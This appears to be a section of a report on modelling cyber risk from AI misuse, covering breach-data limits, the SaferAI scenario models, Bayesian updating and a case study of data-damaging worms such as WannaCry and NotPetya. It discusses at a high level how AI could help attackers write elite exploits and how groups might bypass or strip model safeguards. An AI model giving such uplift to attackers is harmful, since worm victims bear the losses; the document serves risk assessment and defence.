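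Severe attacks may also depend on unusual combinations of factors, and totals for each factor do not show how often they occur together. In the 2026 DBIR, 48% of breaches involved ransomware and 48% involved third parties, such as suppliers. These two groups of breaches could overlap completely, partly or not at all. An analyst would want to know about the overlap because it contains attacks like the one on Change Healthcare. To study such combinations, an analyst needs records of individual cases or detailed accounts of the few attacks that became severe.

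### Which attacks the data miss

Many victims never report an attack, and Verizon complains that a "culture of secrecy" often leaves it without details of the cases it does receive. Reporting rules also differ between industries. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report Executive Summary* (2026) warns that this can make industries look different even when the attacks on them are similar.

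Mandiant calculates its percentages for how attackers got in only from investigations where it could identify the entry point, so patient attackers are especially likely to be missing. Intruders using BRICKSTORM, a stealthy back door, stayed in networks for 393 days on average, while organisations commonly keep their logs for 90 days. By the time someone finds such an intruder, the record of the break-in may be gone. The excluded cases therefore probably include a disproportionate number of well-resourced spies.

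Broad categories also hide differences in severity. OWASP's injection category includes cross-site scripting, which is common but usually does little damage, and SQL injection, which is rarer but does more. An AI model that became better at "injection" could therefore add very little risk or quite a lot. Changes to the categories make it harder to compare years. Mandiant refined its phishing categories for its 2026 edition to separate live conversations from messages that need no human on the other end, so the trend may partly reflect the new categories.

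The age of the data also limits what these sources can show. OWASP asked for test results going back to 2021, and the incidents in M-Trends and the DBIR all happened before the end of 2025, before Claude Mythos Preview came out. Verizon (2026) acknowledged in its press release that its data predate the latest frontier models. Kutscher wrote that Mandiant did not consider 2025 the year when breaches were "the direct result of AI". That is good evidence about 2025, but it doesn't show whether the same was true by late 2026.

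Older data are still useful because they show what attackers could do with less help from AI. For this reason, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses threat intelligence to set the starting point of its risk models. The older figures also help readers avoid blaming AI for every increase. CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026) reports that the DBIR's researchers think exploitation rose mainly because organisations were falling behind on patching.

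### Why the lists are still useful

Lists of common attacks are useful even to an AI developer worried about disasters, because they show where attackers already spend their time. If AI makes that work easier or less expensive, the effect should appear there first. The Frontier Model Forum recommends these sources partly because they help developers see how AI could reduce the labour or cost of an attack at each stage.

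Attackers use voice phishing, for example, because a live conversation gets past filters that would stop an email, but someone has to make each call. M-Trends ranks it as the second most common way into Mandiant's clients. A model that could hold a convincing conversation would remove the need for a human caller, so attackers could try many more victims. This gives developers a reason to test for that ability, even though most of the resulting intrusions would not be severe.

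Early evidence on how attackers use AI fits this argument. Verizon found that most AI-assisted malware development involved well-known techniques. In the median case, 55 existing pieces of malware already used the same technique. Less than 2.5% of the observations involved techniques with at most one known example. Attackers seem to be using AI mostly to do familiar work faster, at least in the detected cases.

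Incident data also supply values for risk factors that affect severe attacks as much as ordinary ones. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of the KEV flaws on their systems in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. Analysts can use figures like these to estimate how many computers a new exploit would reach. The estimate applies whether the attacker wants to steal passwords or shut down hospitals.

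The argument from labour is weaker for attacks that almost nobody can carry out today. If the obstacle is a lack of process knowledge, for instance, there may be no existing activity for AI to make easier and nothing to record in the lists. For this reason, the unusual techniques in Verizon's data deserve a closer look even though their share is small. Verizon had 9,897 observations, so 2.5% would be nearly 250, and a developer would learn more about severe risk from reading those cases than from their percentage.

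## Combining the factors into a risk estimate

To compare targets, techniques and vulnerabilities, an analyst has to put them into one calculation. The usual starting point is the harm that one kind of attack does in an average year:

*expected yearly harm = N × A × P × H*

- *N* is the number of actors who try this kind of attack. It depends on the skill, money and motive the attack requires, and it rises when someone leaks an exploit or sells a ready-made tool.
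- *A* is the number of attempts each actor makes in a year. It depends on the labour each attempt takes and the supply of exposed targets.
- *P* is the probability that an attempt succeeds. It depends on the vulnerability, the attacker's techniques and the target's defences.
- *H* is the average harm from a successful attack. Essentiality, dependence and recovery matter here, along with what the payload does.

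Some risk factors affect several terms. A reliable new exploit raises *P*, but it may also save attackers time, which raises *A*, and allow less skilled groups to attack, which raises *N*. An analyst who changed only *P* would underestimate the exploit's effect on risk.

The result is an average, which can hide the difference between frequent small losses and rare disasters. Expected harm of $100 million a year could mean a thousand attacks that cost $100,000 each, or a 10% chance of one attack that costs $1 billion. Only the billion-dollar attack would count as severe, so an analyst also needs to estimate how likely a single attack is to be severe.

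### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

Suppose an attack has four steps that must all succeed, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.02. Multiplying them gives an overall chance of about 1%. An AI model that made the first step certain would increase the overall chance by a factor of only 1.11, while one that raised the last step from 0.02 to 0.5 would increase it by a factor of 25.

Making a step certain multiplies an attack's chance of success by 1/*p*, where *p* is the step's current probability, so help with one easy step can't raise that chance much. But small gains across many steps can have a large combined effect. In an attack with ten steps, raising each step's probability from 0.8 to 0.9 more than triples the overall chance of success, from 11% to 35%.

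This arithmetic works only if each probability is conditional, meaning it applies to attackers who have already completed the earlier steps. Suppose attackers can get into half of all hospitals, and half of all hospitals would fail to stop them from reaching the records server. Attackers would succeed at 25% of hospitals if the two weaknesses are unrelated, but at 50% if the same badly run hospitals have both.

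Correlation also affects how much AI can increase the risk. A model that got attackers into every hospital would double their success rate in the first case, from 25% to 50%. In the second case, it would not change their success rate, because the additional hospitals they entered would all stop them at the next step.

Attackers' skills at different steps can also be correlated. If only experts can complete the step with a probability of 0.02, the 0.7 for another step may be the experts' success rate. Suppose AI raises the 0.02 to 0.5 by getting many novices past the hard step, and the chance of completing the other step falls to 0.1 because novices are less skilled at it. The overall chance of success then rises by a factor of about 3.6 instead of 25.

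Alternative routes weaken a bottleneck further. Suppose attackers can enter a network with an exploit that works 2% of the time or a stolen password that works 30% of the time. If they can try both and the two are independent, they get in with probability 1 − (0.98 × 0.70), or about 31%. Raising the exploit's chance to 50% brings this to 65%, roughly doubling their chance of success. At a hardened target where stolen passwords don't work, the same improvement multiplies their chance by 25, so the severity of a bottleneck can depend on the target.

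### How SaferAI builds its models

Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, used this formula to estimate how much AI adds to the damage from nine kinds of cyberattack. They published the results in December 2025.

The researchers began by combining types of actor, target and attack. They took the actors from the OC1 to OC5 scale and grouped the critical sectors listed by the US and UK governments to get the targets. For attacks, they started from the seven categories that Rodriguez and colleagues had used. Some of these, such as phishing, are only one step in an attack, so the researchers worked with security experts to turn the categories into complete attacks. They favoured combinations that were common in the past, dropped unrealistic ones and near-duplicates, and kept only those where they expected AI to make a noticeable difference.

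| Actor | Target | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Small and medium-sized organisations | Phishing, then redirecting invoice payments |
| OC2 | Small and medium-sized organisations with valuable data | Data theft and extortion, using bought passwords |
| OC2 | Small and medium-sized firms | Stealing passwords to sell to other criminals |
| OC3 | Banks, retailers, telecoms and internet companies | Flooding a service with traffic |
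| OC3 | Small firms | Ransomware |
| OC3 | Large firms | Ransomware |
| OC4 | Regional electricity company | Sabotage that causes local power cuts |
| OC4 | Major electricity company | Sabotage that cuts off about a million customers |
| OC5 | Large defence contractor | Espionage with malware that rewrites itself |

The researchers chose attacks where they expected AI to help, so their finding that it helps in most of them is weak evidence about cyberattacks in general. They also preferred common attacks, which suits the study of everyday crime better than the study of disasters. The clearest case of severe harm is the attack on a major electricity company, where the attackers want to cause billions of dollars in losses. None of the nine centres on a worm that destroys data, which Halstead and Righetti model separately.

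#### From attack steps to probabilities

For each scenario, the researchers went through the 14 tactics in MITRE ATT&CK and kept those where failure would make the whole attack fail. They split a tactic into techniques only if that would improve the estimate. The model calculates a split tactic's probability of success differently depending on whether attackers need all of the techniques, can try several until one works, or have to pick one.

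The researchers then set the *baseline*, the level of risk without useful help from AI. They based it on police and government reports, security companies' data and past cases, mostly from before attackers made much use of AI. A security expert reviewed each baseline.

To estimate the effect of AI, the researchers used two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real vulnerabilities from programmes that pay researchers for finding flaws. For each factor in the formula, they picked one benchmark and asked what the factor's value would be if attackers had unrestricted use of an AI model that could solve the benchmark's tasks up to a certain difficulty. Some pairings were weak. For example, they linked ransom negotiation to Cybench because Cybench includes cryptography puzzles, but acknowledged that neither benchmark suited negotiation.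 Judging how well benchmarks reflect real attacks is a wider problem for AI developers.

The estimates for ransomware against small firms came from a *Delphi study*, in which experts make estimates separately, discuss their reasons and then revise their answers. Of the 43 security experts the team approached, nine took part. For each question they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. Each expert had to give 50 sets of estimates for this one scenario.

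Repeating that process for the other eight scenarios would have taken too long, so the team used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate answers from five invented experts, including a malware analyst and a network defence specialist. A human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

The last stage is a *Monte Carlo simulation*. A computer draws a random value for each factor from the range that an expert considered plausible, multiplies the values and repeats this many thousands of times. Each round uses values from only one expert, so an expert's pessimism carries across all the factors. The output is a range of possible yearly losses and how likely they are.

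### Ransomware against small firms

The published baseline for this scenario is a single number that depends on many assumptions. It assumes that groups of about ten people rent ransomware from its developers and attack firms with 75 to 250 employees. The groups enter through a flaw in an internet-facing system, steal data, encrypt files and demand a ransom.

To estimate the number of these groups, Murray and colleagues started with about 700 users of rented ransomware. They assumed that about 200 were ten-person groups, that 40% of those attacked firms of this size, that 40% of these both stole and encrypted data, and that 29% of the groups that did both got in through a vulnerability. This left about ten groups, with a plausible range from one to 40.

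Estimates of the share of groups that steal and encrypt data range from 30% to 96%, partly because the sources measured different things. Using 96% instead of 40% would multiply the number of groups, and so the total damage, by 2.4.

The researchers estimated the number of attempts per year in three ways. They got 150 from the time a team has available, 350 from past successes, and 400 from the income a group needs to stay motivated. They settled on 200, giving most weight to the first estimate.

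The probability of success comes from nine steps. The table gives the researchers' most likely value for each step and how much the overall probability would rise if AI made that step certain to succeed and didn't change the others.

| Step | Chance of success | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Getting into the network | 60% | × 1.67 |
| Running malicious code | 50% | × 2.00 |
| Gaining higher permissions | 70% | × 1.43 |
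| Exploring the network | 85% | × 1.18 |
| Moving to other computers | 65% | × 1.54 |
| Collecting data | 90% | × 1.11 |
| Keeping control of the malware | 90% | × 1.11 |
| Sending the data out | 85% | × 1.18 |
| Encrypting files and disrupting work | 80% | × 1.25 |

Multiplying the nine chances gives 6.4%. No step is a severe bottleneck, so perfecting any one of them would at most double the attackers' chance of success, while perfecting all nine would multiply it by about 16.

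Each successful attack costs the victim about $815,000. Recovery accounts for $650,000 of this, and the average ransom for $165,000, since the researchers assumed that 30% of victims pay an average of $550,000. The baseline is therefore:

*10 groups × 200 attempts × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year*

That is 128 successful attacks a year, none of them close to severe. Even if every attempt succeeded, the $1.6 billion total would be spread over 2,000 firms, so this scenario can cause a large yearly loss without a disaster.

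The model's baseline also falls short of the researchers' own reading of the historical record. They estimated three or four successful attacks per criminal per year, or about 35 for a group of ten, but the baseline gives each group about 13. They arrived at 350 attempts per group by assuming that about 10% succeed, but the steps in the model later gave a success rate of 6.4%. At that rate, 35 successes would require almost 550 attempts.

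#### Adding AI to the estimate

With AI at the level of late 2025, the simulated experts' answers gave a most likely loss of about $103 million a year. The $1 million difference from the baseline doesn't measure how much AI added, because the baseline is a simple product and the $103 million is the peak of a simulated distribution.

The late-2025 result can be compared with the result for an AI model that could solve every task in both benchmarks, because both come from simulations. The most likely loss with the stronger model was about $196 million, nearly twice the late-2025 figure. Most simulated losses fell between $9 million and $1.7 billion for late 2025, and between $30 million and $2.9 billion for the stronger model. These ranges overlap so much that the direction of the change is more informative than its size.

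The human experts expected much larger increases in total damage than the simulated experts did, in some comparisons more than ten times as large. The two groups largely agreed about the chance of completing each step, with the simulated experts' answers within 6% of the humans' on average. But the simulated experts often gave lower figures, by up to 70%, for quantities such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack.

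The human experts' estimates were also so skewed that the average loss was higher than at least three quarters of the simulated results. A minority of very bad outcomes therefore accounted for much of the expected harm. If the experts are right, the most likely loss is a poor estimate of the average loss.

### What the nine models found

AI at the level of late 2025 raised the estimated damage in seven of the nine scenarios. The estimate rose most for amateur phishing, because the simulated experts thought AI models could already write personalised emails and research their recipients. Estimated damage was higher still with a model that could solve all the benchmark tasks.

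The estimate fell for espionage and for ransomware against large firms. The simulated experts argued that current AI tools could mislead attackers or slow them down, which is plausible for a skilled team that already has good tools. But Murray and colleagues also attribute the falls to the simulated experts' ranges, which were often narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline. This removed some of the very high values and lowered the average. The falls are therefore weak evidence that AI makes these attacks less dangerous.

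The team also worked out how much each term in the formula contributed to the change, using logarithms because the terms multiply. For example, if AI doubles the number of attackers and quadruples their chance of success, total damage rises eightfold, with one third of the increase attributed to the number of attackers and two thirds to their chance of success. No single term dominated across the nine scenarios, but the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor.

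The five attack steps that tended to matter most were getting in, running code, gaining permissions, moving between computers and causing the final damage. The experts surveyed by Rodriguez and colleagues instead thought weaponization had the highest cost. These results conflict less than they seem to, because SaferAI's ransomware model gives the preparation of tools a 100% chance of success, reasoning that a group without tools never starts an attack. The model can therefore reflect difficulty at that step only through fewer attackers, fewer attempts or less success at later steps.

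SaferAI's general methodology paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), argues that probabilities can identify bottlenecks as well as costs can. This works for steps that attackers try and fail, but less well for obstacles that discourage them from trying, which may include the lack of a powerful exploit.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions. The estimates could be too high because the models hold defences fixed as AI improves and assume that attackers can get round every safeguard on an AI model. They could also be too low because the experts estimated averages without separately modelling rare, enormous losses. The "current" results are out of date, since they are based on an AI model that solves 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench, the best scores the team used in 2025.

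### Updating the estimate with a Bayesian network

A risk estimate is more useful if analysts can revise it as evidence comes in. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, by Jackson, Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley (2026), proposes doing this with Bayesian networks. The group reviewed the thresholds at which AI companies consider cyber risk unacceptable and found that many rely only on benchmarks or narrow scenarios and have little connection to empirical evidence. It argues for numerical thresholds, so that developers can see when they are getting close to one.

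A Bayesian network is a diagram of how uncertain events and quantities affect one another. Each *node* stands for one event or quantity, such as whether an attacker gets into a hospital. A *link* from one node to another means the probability of the second depends on the first. SaferAI's models are Bayesian networks, with benchmark scores at the top and yearly damage at the bottom.

Links can account for the correlation between badly run hospitals' weaknesses. An analyst can add a node for the quality of a hospital's security and link it to both steps of the attack. Learning that attackers got in then raises the estimated probability that security is poor, and therefore that they will reach the records. SaferAI's simplified networks give the probability that a whole attack succeeds, but they cannot always give the probability that one step succeeds given that another has.

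Jackson and colleagues use phishing as their worked example. They examine how AI affects the realism of messages, the choice and profiling of victims, the automation of attacks and the number of messages sent, and how it helps defenders. They then break these findings into measurable variables and combine those into a risk estimate. The probabilities come partly from benchmarks and *red teaming*, in which testers try to make a system do harm. Jackson and colleagues aim to show how developers could build a threshold and do not propose a definitive one.

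An example with invented numbers shows how updating works. Suppose analysts think there is a 20% chance that criminals have widely adopted a new AI phishing tool. If they have, there is a 60% chance that reported break-ins will double this year, compared with 10% if they haven't. Break-ins then double. In 100 such situations, we would expect 12 doublings with wide adoption (20 × 0.6) and 8 without it (80 × 0.1). The chance that criminals have widely adopted the tool therefore rises from 20% to 12 in 20, or 60%, and the network's forecast of future damage rises with it.

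Phishing is a convenient test because it happens often enough to produce plenty of data. An attack that cuts off a million electricity customers might not happen once in a decade, so its probabilities would depend almost entirely on expert judgement and laboratory tests. A network can represent the uncertainty in those probabilities and combine the evidence consistently, but it can't make up for missing evidence.

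Numerical thresholds are normal in some other industries. Murray, Barrett and colleagues note that under American aviation rules, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing must occur less than once per billion flight hours. They hope risk models will eventually support statements such as being 90% confident that expected damage will exceed $1 billion a year if an AI model scores above a certain level. Cyber risk models are still far from supporting such statements, given ranges as wide as those in the ransomware scenario.

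### Asking experts for the total instead

An analyst could skip most of this work, show experts a new AI model and ask how much damage they expect attackers to do with it in a year. The experts could use everything they know about the model, including abilities that two benchmarks might miss. They could also consider how people would react, which the formula omits by treating its terms as independent.

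Those reactions could be large. If AI doubled the success rate in the ransomware scenario, the formula's estimate of yearly damage would rise from $102 million to about $205 million. But higher profits might attract three times as many groups, bringing the total to about $614 million. Firms losing that much might then improve their backups and halve the cost of each attack, cutting the total to about $307 million. Attackers could also run out of easy targets, or governments could intervene. An expert who considered these reactions might give a better forecast than a detailed model that left them out.

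Agreement on narrow questions can also give false confidence. Nine experts might agree on the chance that an attacker moves between computers but still disagree about the yearly damage, because they think the model has the wrong structure. Multiplying their answers would hide that disagreement, because the calculation uses the structure that the organisers chose.

The case for breaking the question down is that experts find narrow questions easier to reason about. If asked to estimate total damage, one expert might picture small firms losing files and another a blackout, so their numbers would differ even if they agreed on the damage from each. A decomposed model has every expert consider the same scenario and, as Murray and colleagues argue, lets critics find the exact number they dispute. Analysts could add the reactions of attackers and defenders to the model, but they would then need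 more estimates from the experts. Experts who answer the broad question may not work through those reactions either.

A direct estimate may well forecast total damage better, particularly when attackers and defenders are adapting quickly. But it does little to identify contributing risk factors, because a single total doesn't show whether the danger comes from more attackers, more attempts, a higher success rate or costlier targets. Analysts can use it to check the decomposed model. If experts expect $1 billion of damage and the formula gives $100 million, either the experts are picturing a different scenario or the formula is missing something important. Asking them to explain the gap should show which.

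## A worked case: worms that destroy data

Halstead and Righetti studied how much more economic damage *data-damaging worms* would do if AI enabled many more people to write the exploits they use. These worms wipe, encrypt or corrupt the data on a large number of the computers they reach. Halstead and Righetti used both methods, a model made of separate factors and a direct question about the total.

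### Why they chose this attack

Halstead and Righetti examined 17 major worms from 1999 to 2017, using a dataset that the researcher Tom Johansmeyer compiled. Only four could destroy data: ILOVEYOU (2000), SirCam (2001), WannaCry (2017) and NotPetya (2017). The others mostly clogged networks with traffic or turned infected machines into a botnet, a group of hijacked computers that sends spam or floods websites. Victims of those other worms can usually recover faster because their files are intact.

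Espionage can do great harm, but much of that harm is political or military and hard to price. Sabotaging infrastructure can be very expensive for the attacker. The Stuxnet malware alone cost a few million to tens of millions of dollars, and the CIA's director during that period estimated the full cost of the operation at $1 billion to $2 billion. A data-damaging worm is far cheaper, and Halstead and Righetti think the main thing would-be attackers lack is a powerful exploit.

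Their model counts only economic damage, so it leaves out any harm to people's health.

### The four features of an elite exploit

An exploit counts as "elite" only if it has all four of these features:

| Feature | Definition | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| No user action | Nobody has to open a file, click a link or visit a page | The worm spreads without waiting for people, and warning them does not stop it |
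| Remote code execution | The attacker's code runs without physical access to the machine | The worm can copy itself to each new machine and release its payload there |
| High privileges | The code has an administrator's permissions or higher | The payload can destroy backups and system files, and the worm can move more easily inside a network |
| Wide use | The exploit works on more than 10 million systems | The number of possible victims is large |

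The SQL Slammer worm of 2003 shows why the last feature matters. It needed no user action and infected 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, but that was only about 75,000 machines.

Elite exploits are expensive. Analysts at the US National Security Agency (NSA) reportedly spent nearly a year on one called EternalBlue. Halstead and Righetti don't know how many analysts worked on it, but if there were between one and five, it cost roughly $180,000 to $910,000. A hacker at level OC2, an individual professional, has at most $10,000 to spend on an operation.

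Brokers who resell such exploits to governments pay $1 million to $7 million for each. If many of the world's 10,000 to 100,000 OC2 hackers could write them, the extra supply should have driven that price down. Halstead and Righetti also found few elite exploits among the zero-days that defenders had caught in use: about one a year from 2020 to 2024 and five in 2025. None came from a hobbyist or an ordinary freelance hacker. They used Claude for this count, and nobody outside has checked it. The count also leaves out any exploit that its owner has kept secret, as the NSA did with EternalBlue for at least five years.

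### The leak of April 2017

The Shadow Brokers stole EternalBlue and other NSA tools before 2017. The NSA warned Microsoft, which released a patch on 14 March 2017. The Shadow Brokers published the tools on 14 April. WannaCry appeared on 12 May, 28 days after the leak, and NotPetya appeared on 27 June, 74 days after the leak.

WannaCry, which the United States blamed on North Korea, encrypted files and demanded a ransom. It infected about 230,000 computers in roughly seven hours, before a researcher registered a web address that the worm was checking, which turned out to be a kill switch. The ransom accounts received only about $250,000.

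NotPetya was a Russian attack on Ukraine. The attackers compromised accounting software that about 80% of Ukrainian firms used, and the worm spread from there through each victim's internal network. It displayed a ransom demand, but victims could not get their data back by paying. It infected about 670,000 computers, including some at companies in Russia and at international companies with offices in Ukraine, such as the shipping company Maersk.

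Halstead and Righetti treat the leak as a natural experiment, because it suddenly gave everyone a capability that only a few states had. The dataset contains no major worm between 2009 and the leak, two in the eleven weeks after it, and none from then until the data end in 2023. A third worm, EternalRocks, appeared within weeks of the leak and used seven of the leaked tools, but it had no destructive payload, and its author withdrew it after the press took notice.

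The attackers may have waited for the leak because they had no elite exploits of their own, or because they were saving the ones they had for espionage. Halstead and Righetti think Russia could probably write elite exploits and North Korea probably could not. If the attackers were saving their exploits, AI use by the most capable states would also be a concern, because a state that could write elite exploits cheaply would have less reason to save them.

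The leak also suggests that ordinary hackers need more than a good exploit. Anyone could download the tools, and some of the many thousands of hackers would surely have liked to cause chaos, yet only two states used the tools for a major destructive worm. Even North Korea's team made serious errors in WannaCry, which may have taken three to 25 months of one person's work. Hackers had only a few months before most victims installed the patch, so some might have succeeded with more time. The leak is therefore stronger evidence that elite exploits were scarce than that the rest of the work is easy.

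### What the two worms cost

Crosignani and colleagues (2023) provide the best evidence on NotPetya. They added up the losses that eight companies reported, which came to $1.8 billion. They also compared those companies' customers with similar firms that were not customers, and estimated that the customers lost another $7.3 billion in revenue. The $9.1 billion total may be too high, because competitors probably picked up some of the lost sales. It may also be too low, because it excludes governments and all Ukrainian companies, even though about three quarters of the infections were in Ukraine.

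Halstead and Righetti also estimated the worldwide cost from a claim by Ukraine's finance minister that the worm had cost the country 0.5% of its GDP. That gave a total of only $2.6 billion, but nobody can verify the claim. They put more weight on the academic study and settled on about $10 billion.

There is no comparable study of WannaCry. If each WannaCry infection had cost as much as a NotPetya infection, about $17,000, the total would be $4 billion. They treat this as an upper limit because WannaCry did less damage to each machine. Scaling up from WannaCry's costs to English hospitals gives about $1 billion, but they have little confidence in that method.

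#### How much worse versions could have cost

Both worms could have spread much further. WannaCry had its kill switch, NotPetya's makers tried to confine it to Ukraine, and many potential victims had probably installed the patch. Halstead and Righetti made three rough estimates of the damage without such limits and compared them with a study by the insurance market Lloyd's.

| Method | Estimated damage |
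|---|---|
| WannaCry keeps doubling every 1.2 hours for another 2 to 13 hours | $6 billion to $3.9 trillion |
| A global NotPetya costs the world 0.5% of its GDP | $408 billion |
| A global NotPetya destroys 5% of the world's computers, at $500 each | $25 billion |
| Lloyd's scenarios, in which a worm encrypts roughly 30 million to 73 million computers | $85 billion to $193 billion |

The third figure seems to contain an arithmetic error. Five per cent of two billion computers is 100 million, and at $500 each they would cost $50 billion to replace, not $25 billion. Both figures leave out lost business, so Halstead and Righetti consider estimates made this way too low.

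The first method's upper estimates are too high. A worm whose infections double every 1.2 hours would grow about a hundredfold in eight hours, but real growth slows as the worm runs out of new victims and defenders disconnect their machines. Damage also grows more slowly than infections. A company that has lost a tenth of its computers may already have to stop work, so losing the rest adds less. For these reasons, Halstead and Righetti think the worst versions would have cost about $100 billion.

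That estimate is for 2017. Security has improved since then, and Microsoft said it knew of no Windows 10 users infected by WannaCry. For a worm released today, the paper uses a range of $10 billion to $150 billion, but it lowers the bottom to $1 billion when applying the model to the survey answers.

### Who would launch a worm, and who could

The model has three factors for each of the five levels of attacker, from OC1 to OC5:

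*expected yearly damage = capability × willingness × damage*

*Capability* is the probability that a randomly chosen actor at that level could launch such a worm within a year. *Willingness* is the probability that at least one actor at that level would do so within the year if they could. Halstead and Righetti estimated both themselves and also asked cybersecurity experts and superforecasters (people who have scored highly in forecasting tournaments). The table shows the median answers on willingness.

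| Level | Authors | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: hobbyist | 99% | 90% | 99% |
| OC2: individual professional | 85% | 85% | 99% |
| OC3: ten experienced hackers | 4% | 60% | 90% |
| OC4: 100 state-level hackers | 4% | 57% | 18% |
| OC5: 1,000 state-level hackers | 3% | 35% | 5% |

The three groups largely agree about individuals. There are about a million hobbyists, so it would take only one in a million to release a destructive worm. From 1998 to 2005, low-skilled hackers launched between four and nine worms with destructive aims.

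For criminal groups, the superforecasters' figure is more than 20 times Halstead and Righetti's. They point out that no such group is known to have released a worm that it expected to cause country-scale destruction. Criminals who attract that much attention can lose the protection of the government that tolerates them. The Ukrainian gang behind Conficker, a worm that infected about 10 million computers in 2008, never used it for a major attack because it had become too conspicuous. But OC3 also includes well-resourced terrorist organisations, which might not care about the consequences. No terrorist group is known to have launched a major worm, but perhaps none has been able to.

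Halstead and Righetti think states have little to gain from worldwide destruction, and Russia learned from NotPetya that a worm can spread back and harm its owner. North Korea worries them most among the OC4 states, because it is short of money and has few computers on the internet for a worm to hit. But it has earned far more from targeted theft, including $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank and up to $1.5 billion from a cryptocurrency exchange. These arguments support a low figure, but not necessarily one as low as 4%. Even within each group, individual answers on every level ranged from close to 0% to more than 60%.

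Capability has two parts: writing the elite exploit and doing everything else the worm requires. Each cell gives the median answers of the authors, the experts and the superforecasters, in that order.

| Level | Can write an elite exploit | Can do the rest, given an exploit |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 0% / 0% / 0% | 1% / 0% / 1% |
| OC2 | 0.1% / 0% / 0.5% | 8% / 0% / 7% |
| OC3 | 6% / 1% / 25% | 33% / 5% / 50% |
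| OC4 | 33% / 27% / 70% | 100% / 55% / 95% |
| OC5 | 95% / 94% / 95% | 100% / 98% / 99% |

### From the factors to a yearly figure

By the paper's estimates, an OC4 state has a 33% chance of being able to write an elite exploit, a 100% chance of being able to carry out the rest of the attack, and a 4% chance of being willing to attack. Multiplying these gives a 1.3% chance of an attack from this level in a year. If the attack caused $40 billion in damage, roughly the geometric midpoint of the paper's range, the expected damage would be about $530 million a year.

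To combine the levels, the model works out the chance that none of them attacks and subtracts it from one:

*P(attack) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)*

With the authors' medians, this gives about a 4% chance of a major worm each year, or $1.7 billion in expected annual damage at $40 billion per attack. Almost all of the expected damage comes from states. The model covers only the first major worm of the year, because that attack might lead defenders to improve their security or inspire imitators.

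The same formula gives about 38% a year with the experts' medians and about 26% with the superforecasters'. Multiplying medians is crude, because possibly no respondent holds that combination of views. Still, the ninefold gap between the paper's result and the experts' comes mainly from different estimates of states' willingness, which no test of an AI model can measure.

#### What happens when AI helps OC2 hackers

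By the authors' figures, OC2 currently poses almost no risk. The chance of an attack is 0.1% × 8% × 85%, or about 0.007% a year, and the expected damage is less than $3 million. If AI raised the 0.1% to 25% and changed nothing else, the risk would be 250 times as high, with a 1.7% chance of an attack and $680 million in expected damage.

That estimate may still be far too low. It assumes that either all OC2 hackers can launch a worm or none can. Suppose instead that 25% of them could write the exploit and 8% of those could do the rest. Then 2% of all OC2 hackers could launch a worm. If only one hacker in the world were willing, the chance that this hacker was also able would be 2%, as in the model. If 50 were willing, the chance that at least one was able would be 64%. Halstead and Righetti acknowledge that a separate factor for the number of actors might have been better.

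The model also simplifies by leaving out any benefit to defenders from the same AI. This makes the result too high, because defenders could use the AI to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them.

### The survey and its results

Halstead and Righetti ran the survey with the Forecasting Research Institute in two waves. The first, in July and August 2025, had 13 superforecasters and eight experts, two of whom answered a shorter version. The second, in December 2025 and January 2026, had 13 superforecasters and four experts. The estimates of capability and willingness above come from the second wave, so each expert median is based on four people's answers.

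Respondents read a 16-page version of the report that left out the authors' estimates, which might have swayed their answers. They could not discuss their answers. The authors surveyed experts they could easily reach, some of whom had commented on drafts of the report, so the respondents may not represent the field.

Respondents compared a world in which AI stopped improving with one that met a condition called "Elite Exploit Uplift". Under this condition, a study at the end of 2025 finds that access to frontier AI models enables 25% of OC2 hackers to find vulnerabilities and write elite exploits within three months of full-time work. Respondents were to assume that anyone could download the models and that they had no safeguards.

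In the risk model, meeting the condition raised the expected damage from the first major worm by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. Halstead and Righetti also asked directly for two totals, both for 2026. The baseline percentages in the table follow from the increases they report.

| Median estimate for 2026 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm that costs at least $10 billion | about 12%, rising to 41% | about 5%, rising to 15% |
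| Expected damage from all data-damaging worms | $15 billion, rising to $67 billion | $10 billion, rising to $33 billion |

All four increases are between threefold and fivefold. The totals are harder to believe, because data-damaging worms cost about $1 billion a year on average from 2009 to 2025, and Halstead and Righetti consider baselines of $10 billion and $15 billion implausible.

Part of the explanation is that extreme cases add a lot to expected damage. The median expert gave about a 0.1% chance of damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, which adds between $1 billion and $10 billion to the expected total. Few people can tell a 0.1% chance from a 0.01% chance, but here the difference can change the estimate by billions of dollars a year.

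However, 17 years is too short a record to rule out a high average. A 3% chance each year of a $150 billion worm would add $4.5 billion a year to the expected damage, but there would still be a 60% chance of seeing no such worm in 17 years. The historical average could therefore easily be too low, even though the respondents' totals are probably too high.

### Safeguards and early access for defenders

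The survey also tested two alternatives to releasing an unprotected model for anyone to download. In the first, the developer keeps control of the model, trains it to refuse requests for exploits and tries to block attempts to bypass the refusals. In the second, the public gets that protected version while Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Google and three groups of vetted security researchers use an unrestricted one. After four months, everyone can download the unrestricted model.

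The median expert and the median superforecaster both thought each policy would lower the risk of a $10 billion worm. Participants disagreed widely about how much, and some expected little effect. Halstead and Righetti found no agreement on which policy would work best.

Respondents expected safeguards to stop individual hackers more often than they stop skilled groups. That would still be useful, because the uplift condition changes individuals' abilities most, while the leading states can already write elite exploits. But many respondents worried that a skilled group could steal the model, remove its safeguards and sell exploits to everyone else. Refusals would also block honest researchers looking for flaws to fix.

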